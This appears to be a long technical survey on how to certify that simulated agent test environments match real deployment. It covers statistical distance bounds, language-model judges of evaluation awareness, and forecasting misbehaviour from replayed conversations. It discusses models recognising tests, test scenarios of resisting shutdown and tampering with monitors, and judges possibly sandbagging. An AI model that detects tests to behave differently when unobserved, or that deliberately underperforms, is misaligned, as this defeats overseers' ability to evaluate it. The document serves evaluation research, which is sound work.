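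The theorem does not apply to lower bounds, which need only one detector. An upper bound must rule out every detector, including one that contains the list. An agent that has never seen the list would probably behave the same way with both simulators, so this detector does not matter in practice. But to rule it out, the evaluator must assume something about the agent or the simulator, and the theorem covers only bounds derived without such assumptions.

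### Data with a limited number of outcomes

If only K different responses are possible, enough data will produce a useful bound. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) determine in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* how many samples an evaluator needs to distinguish two identical distributions from two that are at least a fixed distance apart. If that distance is a total variation distance of g, the number of samples grows in proportion to the larger of K^(2/3)/(2g)^(4/3) and K^(1/2)/(2g)².

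Their test counts how often each outcome occurs among the simulated responses (X) and the real ones (Y). It then adds up the following over all outcomes that occur:

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

If the distributions are identical, each occurrence is equally likely to come from either sample, and the expected total is zero. A large total indicates a difference. An outcome that occurs only once contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so only repeated outcomes affect the total.

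A certificate that only a perfect simulator can obtain is of little use. Evaluators need a test that accepts simulators within some small distance and rejects those beyond a larger one, and this takes far more data. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show how the requirement rises from about K^(2/3) to about K/log K as the smaller distance approaches a fixed fraction of the larger one. Ignoring constant factors and the effect of the distances themselves, the numbers are:

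| Possible outcomes (K) | Samples to tell identical from far (K^(2/3)) | Samples to tell close from far (K/log K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 145 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 36 billion |

The number of extra samples the test needs depends on the smaller distance divided by the square of the larger. Halving both distances doubles this ratio, so the test needs more samples even though the larger distance is still the same multiple of the smaller.

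Transcripts are discrete because they consist of tokens, but K, the number of possible transcripts, is extremely large. A transcript with 100 places where either of two words could occur has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. Two long transcripts are therefore practically never identical, and when no two match, Chan and colleagues' total is exactly zero whether the simulator is good or bad.

The proof of the impossibility theorem also applies here, with small changes. Suppose every tool response contains a random 100-bit request ID, and the evaluator has a million responses from each side. The imaginary second simulator now stores 10^15 responses. A million draws from this list contain a repeat with probability at most 0.0005, and a real response is on the list with probability below 10^(−15). Any valid bound on TV must therefore be within 10^(−15) of 1 in more than 94.9% of repetitions, even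 if the simulator is perfect.

The evaluator can delete the IDs before the check, but then has to assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on them. This assumption is reasonable for request IDs, but less so for file names or the wording of error messages, which also make transcripts unique.

### Blurring the data

Hore and Barber propose a weaker distance, blurred TV, for which a valid upper bound can be informative. Blurred TV is the TV between the simulated and real distributions after independent random noise is added to every item from each. The bandwidth, h, determines the amount of noise. If the noise is normally distributed, h is its standard deviation in each dimension.

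Suppose the simulator rounds response times to the nearest 10 milliseconds and the real system does not. TV is 1, because a detector can tell the two apart by checking whether a time is a multiple of 10. Adding 50 milliseconds of noise to both masks the rounding, so blurred TV is close to zero.

Blurred TV is never larger than TV, and it approaches TV as h shrinks. As h grows, it approaches zero, however different the distributions are. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and −1, TV is 0.68. Blurred TV is 0.52 with h = 1 and 0.25 with h = 3.

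To compute the upper bound, the evaluator replaces each simulated item with a bell curve of width h centred on it, and averages the curves. They do the same for the real items and calculate the TV between the two averages. They then add a margin for sampling error. For *n* simulated and *m* real items and an error rate of α, it is

√(½ × ln(1/α) × (1/n + 1/m)).

At 95% confidence, this is 0.055 with 1,000 items on each side and 0.017 with 10,000.

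The bound is valid whatever the distributions look like. Chance differences between the samples add to the measured distance, so on average it is at least as large as the true blurred TV. Replacing one of *n* items changes the measured distance by at most 1/*n*, so it rarely falls below its own average by more than the margin.

Calculating the exact TV between the averaged curves is slow, so Hore and Barber estimate it from random draws and enlarge the margin to allow for the extra error. With 1,000 items on each side and 100,000 draws, the total margin is about 0.065.

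A certificate for blurred TV limits how much an agent's behaviour can change if the agent sees the noisy data. The evaluator can add this noise to some data, such as response times, though not to the text of an error message. If they add the same noise to the response times in both the simulation and the target, the blurred TV of the times is the TV of the times that the agent sees.

Otherwise, the evaluator has to assume that the original distributions are smooth. Hore and Barber show that the difference between TV and blurred TV is then at most proportional to h. For example, if simulated and real response times are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, noise a tenth as large lowers the TV by at most 0.064. The assumption fails for the rounded times, whose distribution consists of spikes, and the noise hides the entire difference.

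#### Choosing the bandwidth

If h is very small, the bell curves of different items don't overlap, and the measured distance is close to 1 even for a perfect simulator. If h is large, the bound is low but not very informative. The evaluator must not try several values of h and report the most favourable result as if it were the only one. They can instead choose h on half of the data and compute the bound on the other half.

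Alternatively, they can use a version of the bound that holds for all bandwidths at once, but its margin is 0.10 instead of 0.055 with 1,000 items on each side. To choose h with this version, Hore and Barber suggest pooling the simulated and real items, splitting the pool at random into two halves, and finding the smallest h at which the bound on the distance between the halves is below the tolerance. The halves come from the same population, so this h is roughly the finest resolution at which the data could certify a perfect simulator.

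#### High dimensions

Blurring works poorly for data with many dimensions, such as text embeddings, which often have a thousand or more. Points in such a space tend to be far apart, so moderate noise does not make their bell curves overlap. For example, two points drawn uniformly at random from a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart. With h = 0.1 and 1,000 points in each sample, the measured blurred TV is almost exactly 1 even when both samples come from the same distribution.

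Raising h eventually makes the bound small, however accurate or inaccurate the simulator is. With h = 16, blurred TV is at most 0.05 for any two distributions inside the ball, so a perfect simulator and a terrible one would get the same certificate. Hore and Barber prove that no other method avoids this problem in high dimensions, where every assumption-free bound on blurred TV is close to 1 unless h is large.

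The negative result applies to data that fill the space fairly evenly. If the data lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface, blurred TV behaves as it would on that surface alone. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the surface is or whether it exists, because the bound is valid either way, though it will be high if the data are too spread out. Embeddings of tool responses may have this structure, but a certificate for embeddings doesn't cover details that the embeddings omit.

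### Kernel equivalence tests

The impossibility theorem does not apply to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gives little weight to very fine differences between distributions. Liu and Gandy turn MMD into an equivalence test:

1. Choose a kernel and a tolerance θ before looking at the data.
2. Compute the MMD between the simulated and real samples.
3. Resample the simulated items with replacement and compute the MMD between the resampled set and the original one. Do the same for the real items, and add the two values.
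4. Repeat step 3 many times and find the value that 95% of the sums do not exceed.
5. Declare equivalence if this value plus the MMD from step 2 is below θ.

The true MMD is at most the observed MMD plus each sample's distance from the distribution it was drawn from. Nobody can observe those two distances, so resampling is used to estimate how large they are likely to be.

Liu and Gandy also describe a test that treats the observed MMD² as normally distributed. It detects equivalence more often than the resampling version, but the normal approximation becomes inaccurate when the true MMD is close to zero, where a good simulator should be. They compared images of handwritten 1s with mixtures of 1s and 3s, repeating each test 100 times. The normal version declared equivalence too often when the true MMD was at or above the tolerance, whereas the resampling version kept to its 5% error rate.

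The resampling version is slightly conservative. With a tolerance chosen to give it 80% power for identical distributions, its actual power was close to 100%.

For any fixed pair of distributions, both tests guarantee an error rate of 5% or less only in the limit as the samples grow, and how quickly the error rate approaches that limit depends on the pair. With 1,000 responses, the evaluator has to assume that the limit is a good approximation, so a pass is weaker than a certificate with a stated finite-sample guarantee.

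An MMD tolerance is also hard to convert into a limit on differences in behaviour. A kernel that checks only whether two items fall into the same one of K categories makes this possible, because the TV between the category frequencies is then at most ½ × √K × MMD. If MMD is at most 0.02, TV is at most 0.017 with three categories. With 10,000 categories the limit is 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

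### Categories fixed in advance

An evaluator can also sort the responses into categories and certify the TV between the category frequencies directly. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a sampling margin that limits the error in both directions. The margin is √(m/n) + √(2 ln(2/β)/n) for *m* categories, *n* items on each side and an error rate of β. With 100 categories and 10,000 items on each side, it is 0.127 at 95% confidence.

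An evaluator who needs only an upper bound can use a smaller margin, because Hore and Barber's argument also applies to category frequencies. The observed total variation distance is on average at least as large as the true one, so a margin of 0.017 is enough with 10,000 independent items on each side, regardless of the number of categories. In a matched environment, each simulated item may depend on its real counterpart, so the margin rises to 0.024, provided the pairs are independent of one another.

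More categories still make the certificate worse, because chance differences between the samples add up. The following table shows what a perfect simulator would typically get with 10,000 independent items on each side, if all categories are equally common:

| Categories | Observed TV between the samples | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
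| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The evaluator must choose the categories without looking at the data used for the certificate. Otherwise they could merge exactly those categories that happen to differ. They may use other data. For example, they could train a classifier on one set of sessions, define ten categories by ranges of its score, and count how many fresh responses fall into each range.

The certificate limits how much an agent's behaviour can change only if the agent treats all members of a category alike. Finer categories make that assumption more plausible but require more data.

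### A fixed list of detectors

Instead of simplifying the data, an evaluator can limit the detectors. They write down a list of *k* detectors before the check, apply each one to the complete responses, and record its advantage. With *n* simulated and *m* real items, all the true advantages are within

√(½ × ln(2k/α) × (1/n + 1/m))

of the observed ones with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expected value. The evaluator divides the permitted error α equally among 2*k* statements, one for each direction and each detector.

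For 1,000 detectors and 10,000 items on each side, the margin is 0.033 at 95% confidence. If no observed advantage is larger than 0.02 in either direction, all 1,000 true advantages are below 0.053. Using a million detectors would raise the margin only to 0.042.

The items can be entire transcripts, because the margin does not depend on their length or on how many transcripts are possible. The detectors can be anything that outputs a label, including trained classifiers, as long as the evaluator trains them on other data. An agent's behaviour can also serve as a detector. The evaluator gives the agent each simulated and each real prefix and records whether it then tries to delete a file.

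The bound also covers any random mixture of the listed detectors, because the mixture's advantage is an average of theirs. It doesn't cover combinations such as "flag the response if detectors 5 and 9 both flag it". Suppose detector 5 checks whether an error message mentions a file, and detector 9 checks whether that file is missing. Each may have no advantage alone, even though an error message that mentions a missing file reveals that the response came from the simulator. The evaluator can add such combinations to the list, but only the ones they think of.

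The certificate remains true of the listed detectors, but each new generation of models calls for a new list and fresh data.

### Bounds by construction

Sometimes the evaluator knows how the simulated environment differs from its target, because they built it, and can bound TV with a coupling.

In an example from Hore and Barber's proof, a customer-service agent answers 100 messages in each run. Every message in the target is new, while the simulator picks each one at random from an archive of a million real messages. If the archived messages are independent draws from the same distribution as new ones, the only difference is that the simulator may pick a message twice. A run contains 4,950 pairs of messages, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a repeat, so the TV distance between simulator and target runs is at most about 0.005.

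The bound of 0.005 assumes a random archive, so it holds for agents that have no information about the archive's contents. It is compatible with the impossibility theorem, in which a simulator that picks from a stored list has a TV of 1, because the theorem's detector has the list. An agent whose training data included the archive might recognise the messages, and the bound would not apply to it. The evaluator therefore has to keep the archive out of the training data.

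For a coding agent, the best way to build the simulation is usually to run the target's own code and imitate only the network. Maurer's result then bounds TV by the probability that a run contains a network request. The two environments are identical until the first request, so a request is equally likely in both, and the evaluator can estimate its probability from simulated runs alone. If 40 of 1,000 independent runs contain a network request, TV is at most 0.052 with 95% confidence. If none do, it is at most 0.003.

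This is the only certificate here that can do this without data from the target. It also works for transcripts of any length, because the evaluator estimates only one probability.

A bound based on the share of runs that encounter a known difference is valid only if everything else is identical, which engineers have to establish by inspecting the system. A container may run the same programs as a user's machine and still have a different host name, clock or set of environment variables. Any of these differences counts if the agent can observe it. If the environment variables differ, an agent that prints them at the start of every session would raise the share of differing runs to 100%. Engineers can remove many of these differences by copying the settings. They cannot copy an outside company's server, so every run that reaches one counts towards the bound, however good the imitation is.

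## Language models as detectors

A classifier usually works from features or embeddings, which omit much of a long transcript. A language model can read the whole transcript and has enough knowledge of software and users to assess it without training examples. It can also give reasons, as Schruben's experts did. Evaluators call a language model in this role a judge.

The judge is often the model under test, or another instance of it, because that model's ability to recognise a test could distort the results. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) choose their judge this way in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They use Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the tool responses for the model under test.

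A judge without examples can rely only on its prior assumptions about what a test looks like. A trained classifier could learn from a few dozen sessions that only simulated responses end with a certain invisible character, but a judge that reads one transcript has no evidence that real responses lack it. The agent under test has the same limitation unless its training data included real sessions. A judge's verdict is therefore a useful supplement to the tests described earlier, not a replacement for them.

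### Three measurements

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. They measured evaluation awareness in three ways:

1. Show a model one transcript and ask whether it comes from a test.
2. Show it a simulated and a real transcript and ask which one is more likely to be the test.
3. Count how often the model under test mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test.

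The answers to a direct question mean little unless the evaluator also asks about real transcripts. If a judge calls 90% of simulated transcripts tests, but also 85% of real ones, its advantage is only 0.05. Judges do sometimes mistake real transcripts for tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it sometimes gave very low ratings to real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

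Asking may also suggest the idea of a test to the judge. Li and colleagues report AUC because it does not change if this raises every transcript's score equally. They concede that the effect may vary between transcripts. They also assume that the judge answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

Asking the judge to pick the simulated transcript from a pair avoids the problem of calibration, since the judge only has to rank the two. But the evaluator tells the judge that one of them is a test, which an agent at work doesn't know. If the real transcripts are too similar to each other, the judge can also pick the simulated one just because it differs from them. Kissane and colleagues tried hiding one simulated transcript among many real chats, and the judge noted in its reasoning that this transcript was much longer than the others. Many real conversations are long, so the judge had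 probably picked the odd one out rather than recognised a test. This is harder with only two transcripts, but still possible.

Counting how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test avoids planting the idea with a question. But the count misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words, or that the evaluator can't read. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never did, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning. A remark also doesn't show a settled belief, since the models often mentioned a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

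The auditor can also lower the count. In Petri, it may return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again after the model voices suspicion, so the final version may contain no such remark. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate rates for the last version, any version and the average over versions.

Another language model usually counts these remarks, and it makes mistakes. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person score 65 transcripts in which at least one judge had flagged a remark. The average score from two recent models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correlated at 0.80 with the person's scores, compared with about 0.25 for the older GPT-5.4. Opus 5 underrated awareness by about one point on a ten-point scale when it had to score forty properties in one call instead of awareness alone. Nobody read the transcripts that no judge had flagged, so the number of remarks that every judge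 missed is unknown.

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and prompted recognition as closer to an upper bound. The second claim is questionable because prompted recognition depends heavily on how the evaluator asks.

### The realism win rate

The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge finds a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one. An evaluator forms the pairs by matching each simulated transcript with every transcript in a set of real ones. Kissane and colleagues prefer the win rate to single ratings because it varies smoothly, while the ratings cluster around a few values. This makes it useful for measuring small improvements.

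The judge's accuracy is 1 minus the win rate, so a win rate of 10% means the judge is right on 90% of pairs. Ignoring sampling error, this implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.55 between simulated and real transcripts.

A judge with a win rate of 50% is right as often as a guesser. This doesn't show that the transcripts are alike, or even that the judge can't tell them apart. If the evaluator balances the order, a judge that always picks the second transcript has a win rate of 50% whatever the transcripts contain. As with an AUC of 0.5, the verdicts may even separate simulated from real transcripts perfectly, because half of the simulated ones beat every real one and the other half lose to them all. An evaluator can detect this pattern by checking the win rate of each simulated transcript.

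A win rate above 50% is also no better than one of 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a win rate of 66% when Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary Petri audits of itself. Haiku could tell simulated transcripts from real ones to some extent, but it tended to mistake the simulated ones for real.

In the same experiment, the result depended strongly on the judge. The same auditor built the audits from the same instructions, and each model again judged audits of itself. The win rate was 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. An evaluator who used only Haiku as a judge would have found no sign that the simulations looked artificial.

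Win rates also depend on the transcript's format and how much of it the judge sees. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that moving the system prompt and tool definitions from after the conversation to before it changed the win rates, especially for Opus 4.7. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that helping an auditor write realistic first messages raised the win rate when the judge saw only the first message, but not when it saw the entire transcript.

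### Position effects and single scores

Menon (2026), working with Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, tested how much the win rate depends on the order of the transcripts. The simulated set was ten Petri transcripts of a coding agent, five from a scenario where the agent could resist being shut down and five from one where it could tamper with a system that monitored it. The real set was ten technical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 served as judges, each with up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Each judge compared every simulated transcript with every real one three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons per scenario.

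Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. The simulated transcript's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it came second than when it came first with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Sonnet wrote that one simulated transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but "reflects a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

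The judges also rated each transcript on its own, from 0 for synthetic to 10 for real, and Menon averaged three ratings. Every simulated transcript scored no higher than any real one, so these ratings predict a win rate of 0%. Yet the win rates over both orders were 28% to 45% for Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% for Opus:

| Judge | Position effect | Win rate, both orders | Win rate predicted from single ratings |
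|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 28% to 45% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 4.4% to 7% | 0% |

The position effect explains part of this conflict. The win rate in the less favourable position can't be below zero, so the average over both orders is at least half the position effect. For Sonnet this minimum is 15% to 21.5%, however different the transcripts are. For Opus it is 3.5% to 4.5%, which is at least half of the observed rate. Balancing the order, as Menon recommends, stops an evaluator from getting a better result just by placing the simulated transcript second, but it leaves the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if the judge ignored position. It would help to report separately the pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

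The sample is small, since the 300 comparisons per scenario involve only five simulated transcripts, and both judges come from one company. Menon repeated the test of position effects with audits that used real system prompts and code, and Sonnet showed a similar bias. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus never picked one of these simulated transcripts, even in the favoured position, so there was no bias to measure.

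The transcripts also differ in content. The simulated ones are long coding sessions with tool calls, and the real ones are shorter chats. This may partly explain why single ratings separated them perfectly, so the judges might not have separated simulated coding sessions from real ones equally well.

Even so, Sonnet's ratings ranked these transcripts perfectly, although it chose wrongly in 28% to 45% of pairs. A model can therefore do poorly on pairs and still distinguish the transcripts when it rates them individually. Menon leaves open which format better reflects the awareness that matters. Rating a single transcript seems closer to the agent's situation, since an agent sees one environment with nothing to compare it to.

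The order of the transcripts may also explain an inconsistency in Ahlqvist and colleagues' data. They built audits in two ways and compared the two versions with a real transcript and with each other. In 13 of 250 cases, the version that did better against the real transcript lost the direct comparison. They suggest that the transcripts may be realistic in different respects. But in all 13 cases, the version that did better against the real transcript had won in one order and lost in the other, so the judge's sensitivity to order alone could have produced the contradiction.

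### EvalDetectBench

EvalDetectBench, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, uses direct questions about single transcripts. It builds on a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, who collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models whether each came from a test. The best AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

The new collection has 746 trajectories, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 probe questions. Most ask directly whether the interaction is a test. Three are indirect, such as one asking whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. A transcript's score is the share of a judge's questions whose answers indicate a test.

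Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for one model and used them for all. Li and colleagues chose a set for each judge. They took about a fifth of the transcripts, tried every combination of up to five questions, and kept the one with the highest AUC. There are 21,699 such combinations, so the best will look better on those transcripts than it really is. They therefore also checked it on transcripts not used to choose it, where the chosen questions did at least as well as the old set for three of four models and about equally well for the fourth. In the full benchmark, the new choice raised the AUC by up to 0.08 for some judges and not at all for others.

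The wording of the question can reverse a judge's answer. When asked about the origin of transcripts from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the interaction came from a benchmark. When asked about the motive for the interaction, it nearly always answered that someone wanted a practical task done. An evaluator who asked only about motive would have concluded that GPT-5.4 does not recognise SWE-bench.

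Across 12 judges, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Opus 4.6. All of them can therefore distinguish these evaluations from these deployment transcripts, but the AUC doesn't measure how faithful a simulation is, because many of the evaluations are exam questions, which no simulator could make look like a coding session. Format also helps distinguish the two sets. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment ones, so labeling every chat "evaluation" and everything else "deployment" gives an AUC of about 0.60.

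Li and colleagues also found that judges' scores depend on which model wrote the transcript. They had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like deployment, mostly because of their style. When each judge wrote its own reply to the same opening messages, the differences shrank, and the judges rated the requests that users had sent to Opus 4.5 the most like tests.

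Replacing up to nine messages at the end of a transcript with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family and offer a statistical correction for evaluators who cannot. A check on a simulated environment can avoid the problem by running the same agent in both the simulation and its target.

### When the topic gives the test away

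A judge may recognise a test from the task alone, even if every tool response is perfect. Souly and colleagues distinguish test awareness caused by the task, for example by a request to weaken a safety monitor, from test awareness caused by the environment, for example by an implausible error message. To isolate the environment's effect, they took their own staff's Claude Code sessions, had a language model summarise the task in each, and ran those tasks again in the simulation.

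On these ordinary tasks, the best judge picked out the simulated transcript in 62% of pairs, and most judges did worse than chance. When asked directly whether a session was a test, the models said yes about as often for real sessions as for simulated ones. When the simulated transcripts contained opportunities for sabotage, the judges recognised them far more often and mentioned the high stakes in their reasoning.

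Souly and colleagues describe the result on ordinary tasks as near chance, but if the judge's true accuracy is 62%, TV is at least 0.13. Some of that distance may be unrelated to the environment, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge's simulated sessions came from the judge itself. The best judge, the preview of Opus 4.5, may have noticed a difference in style between the two models.

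Real conversations can also look like tests because of their topic. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose the more realistic of two real transcripts, it chose harmful WildChat requests least often and ordinary coding sessions most often. The pattern was weaker with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. A low win rate for a simulated shutdown scenario may therefore reflect the judge's general tendency to rate such scenarios as unrealistic, which a better simulator would not change.

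How much this matters depends on the target environment. Souly and colleagues point out that if alarming tasks were equally common in deployment, a model would be just as suspicious of them there, and the test would still be representative. But nobody yet deploys models in many of the situations that evaluators worry about.

The fairest way to check the environment is to compare two transcripts that begin with the same request. Matching can make the judge more accurate, because differences between tasks no longer obscure differences between environments. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulated sessions with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. With Opus 4.7, the win rate was 15% against the real session with the same opening message and 22% against all 50.

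A good result on ordinary tasks may not carry over to unusual ones. To simulate an opportunity for sabotage, the auditor has to invent files and messages that no recorded session contains, and it may do this less convincingly than it imitates a routine bug fix.

### How long a pass lasts

If a judge fails to recognise a simulation, the result holds only for that model, prompt, format and amount of reasoning. A model that reasons for longer might find inconsistencies that a quick reading misses. Better questions can also overturn the result with the same model, as the gains from choosing questions for each judge show.

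New models are a more regular threat. In EvalDetectBench, the newest model from each closed-source developer had the highest AUC in its family. OpenAI's rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025) to 0.83 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), and Google's from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). Some of the increase may come from the transcripts rather than the judges, because each model produced its own agent trajectories. The list of models is already out of date, since OpenAI was writing about GPT-6.2 by December 2026.

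Results on simulated coding sessions support the same conclusion. After the case study, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) ran sabotage evaluations on a newer set of models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When asked, all of them reliably distinguished the scenarios from deployment data, though they may have done so from the topic alone. Ahlqvist and colleagues' matched sessions rule out that explanation. Even with their best single method for making the simulation more realistic, its win rate stayed below 20% against Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so these judges were right in more than 80% of pairs. The best judge in the earlier study was right in 62%. The two studies used different tasks and simulators, so the gap does not cleanly measure how quickly judges improve.

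An upper bound on TV remains valid as language models improve, unless the simulator, the target environment or the agent's policy changes. But if one language model can't tell the simulator from its target, the next model still might, so an evaluator should treat a pass from a language-model judge as no longer valid when a new model arrives. OpenAI accordingly expects to improve its simulations as models advance and to keep checking that their results predict behaviour in deployment.

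If the evaluator has kept simulated and real transcripts from the same older agent, the new model can judge them as part of the recheck, without any new runs. The comparison is still fair because both sets share the older agent's style. But only new runs can test the commands that the new agent adds. Using a judge more capable than the agent under test leaves some margin. Using judges from several developers is better still, since models differ in which features they flag as signs of simulation.

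All of this assumes that the judge is trying to answer correctly. Ahlqvist and colleagues warn, in a shorter account of the work in their paper *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, that future models may deliberately do badly when asked to tell tests from deployment. To check for this, an evaluator can include crude simulations that weaker models recognise easily. If a stronger model fails to recognise those, its failure to recognise the good simulations is not evidence that they are realistic.

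## Looking real and predicting real behaviour

A simulation can wrongly predict what an agent will do in deployment even if a judge mistakes it for the real environment, and it can predict correctly even if it is plainly artificial.

Suppose a command that deletes old files requires confirmation 30% of the time in the target environment but never in the simulator, and a coding agent cancels half of the deletions it has to confirm. A judge who has no examples from either environment finds both kinds of transcript plausible and can only guess which is which. But the agent completes every deletion in the simulator and only 85% of them in the target.

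The total variation distance (TV) between the two environments' responses is 0.30 here, so the rate of a given behaviour could differ between them by up to 30 percentage points. A TV near zero would rule out a difference this large, but the judge's failure to tell the environments apart does not.

Now suppose the simulator reproduces the confirmations perfectly but adds the word "sandbox" to every folder name. TV is 1, because a detector that looks for the word is always right. If the agent ignores the word, however, it behaves identically in both environments, so the simulation predicts its behaviour perfectly. The evaluator has to compare the agent's behaviour in the two environments, as well as their appearance, to find out whether it ignores the word.

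Whether a simulator predicts real behaviour also depends on which behaviour is being studied. A simulator whose network never fails may correctly show which of two agents writes better code, but it can't show what either agent does when a download fails.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues checked a simulation in both ways. Besides the coding sessions described earlier, they used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave:

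1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another language model, the grader, label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

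Each simulated conversation contains only one new reply, so errors have little chance to accumulate. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

To check realism, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reply to prefixes from its own recorded conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then classified whole conversations as real traffic or tests. These copies labelled 5.12% of 224,000 simulated conversations and 5.38% of 300,000 real ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of trajectories from traditional tests.

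The gap of 0.26 percentage points is about four times its standard error of 0.06 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the conversations are independent. But the gap is tiny, and implies only that TV is at least 0.0026, before any margin for sampling error.

But similar flag rates don't put an upper bound on TV. GPT-5.2 could flag 5% of each set for different reasons, while every simulated reply in the other 95% contained something no real reply does. The rates would probably have been similar even with a poor simulator, because everything before the last reply was real in both sets. Williams and colleagues report that the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Such conversations are about as common in the simulated set, because its conversations begin with the same kind of traffic.

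GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replaying real conversations removes those cues, and the flag rates are good evidence that it does.

Williams and colleagues also used two monitors to check the model's reasoning, one for statements that the model was in an alignment test and the other for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario.

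| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

All three rates are lower in the simulation than in real use. In the second row, the percentages correspond to roughly 21 simulated and 54 real conversations, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The difference of 11 per 100,000 is negligible for common behaviours, but it is as large as the rates of some misbehaviours the simulation has to forecast.

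### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about tool results. GPT-5.4's actual rates for these categories ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict whether each rate would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test showed no change.

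For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, about as often as a coin flip would. This matters because a developer doesn't know before a release which changes will be large, only how large the simulation predicts they will be. Going by the paper's rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is still useful, although 12 cases from three releases is a small sample.

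The predicted rates were also close to the real ones overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation.

A harder baseline to beat is the forecast that every rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation therefore helps mainly when behaviour changes, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

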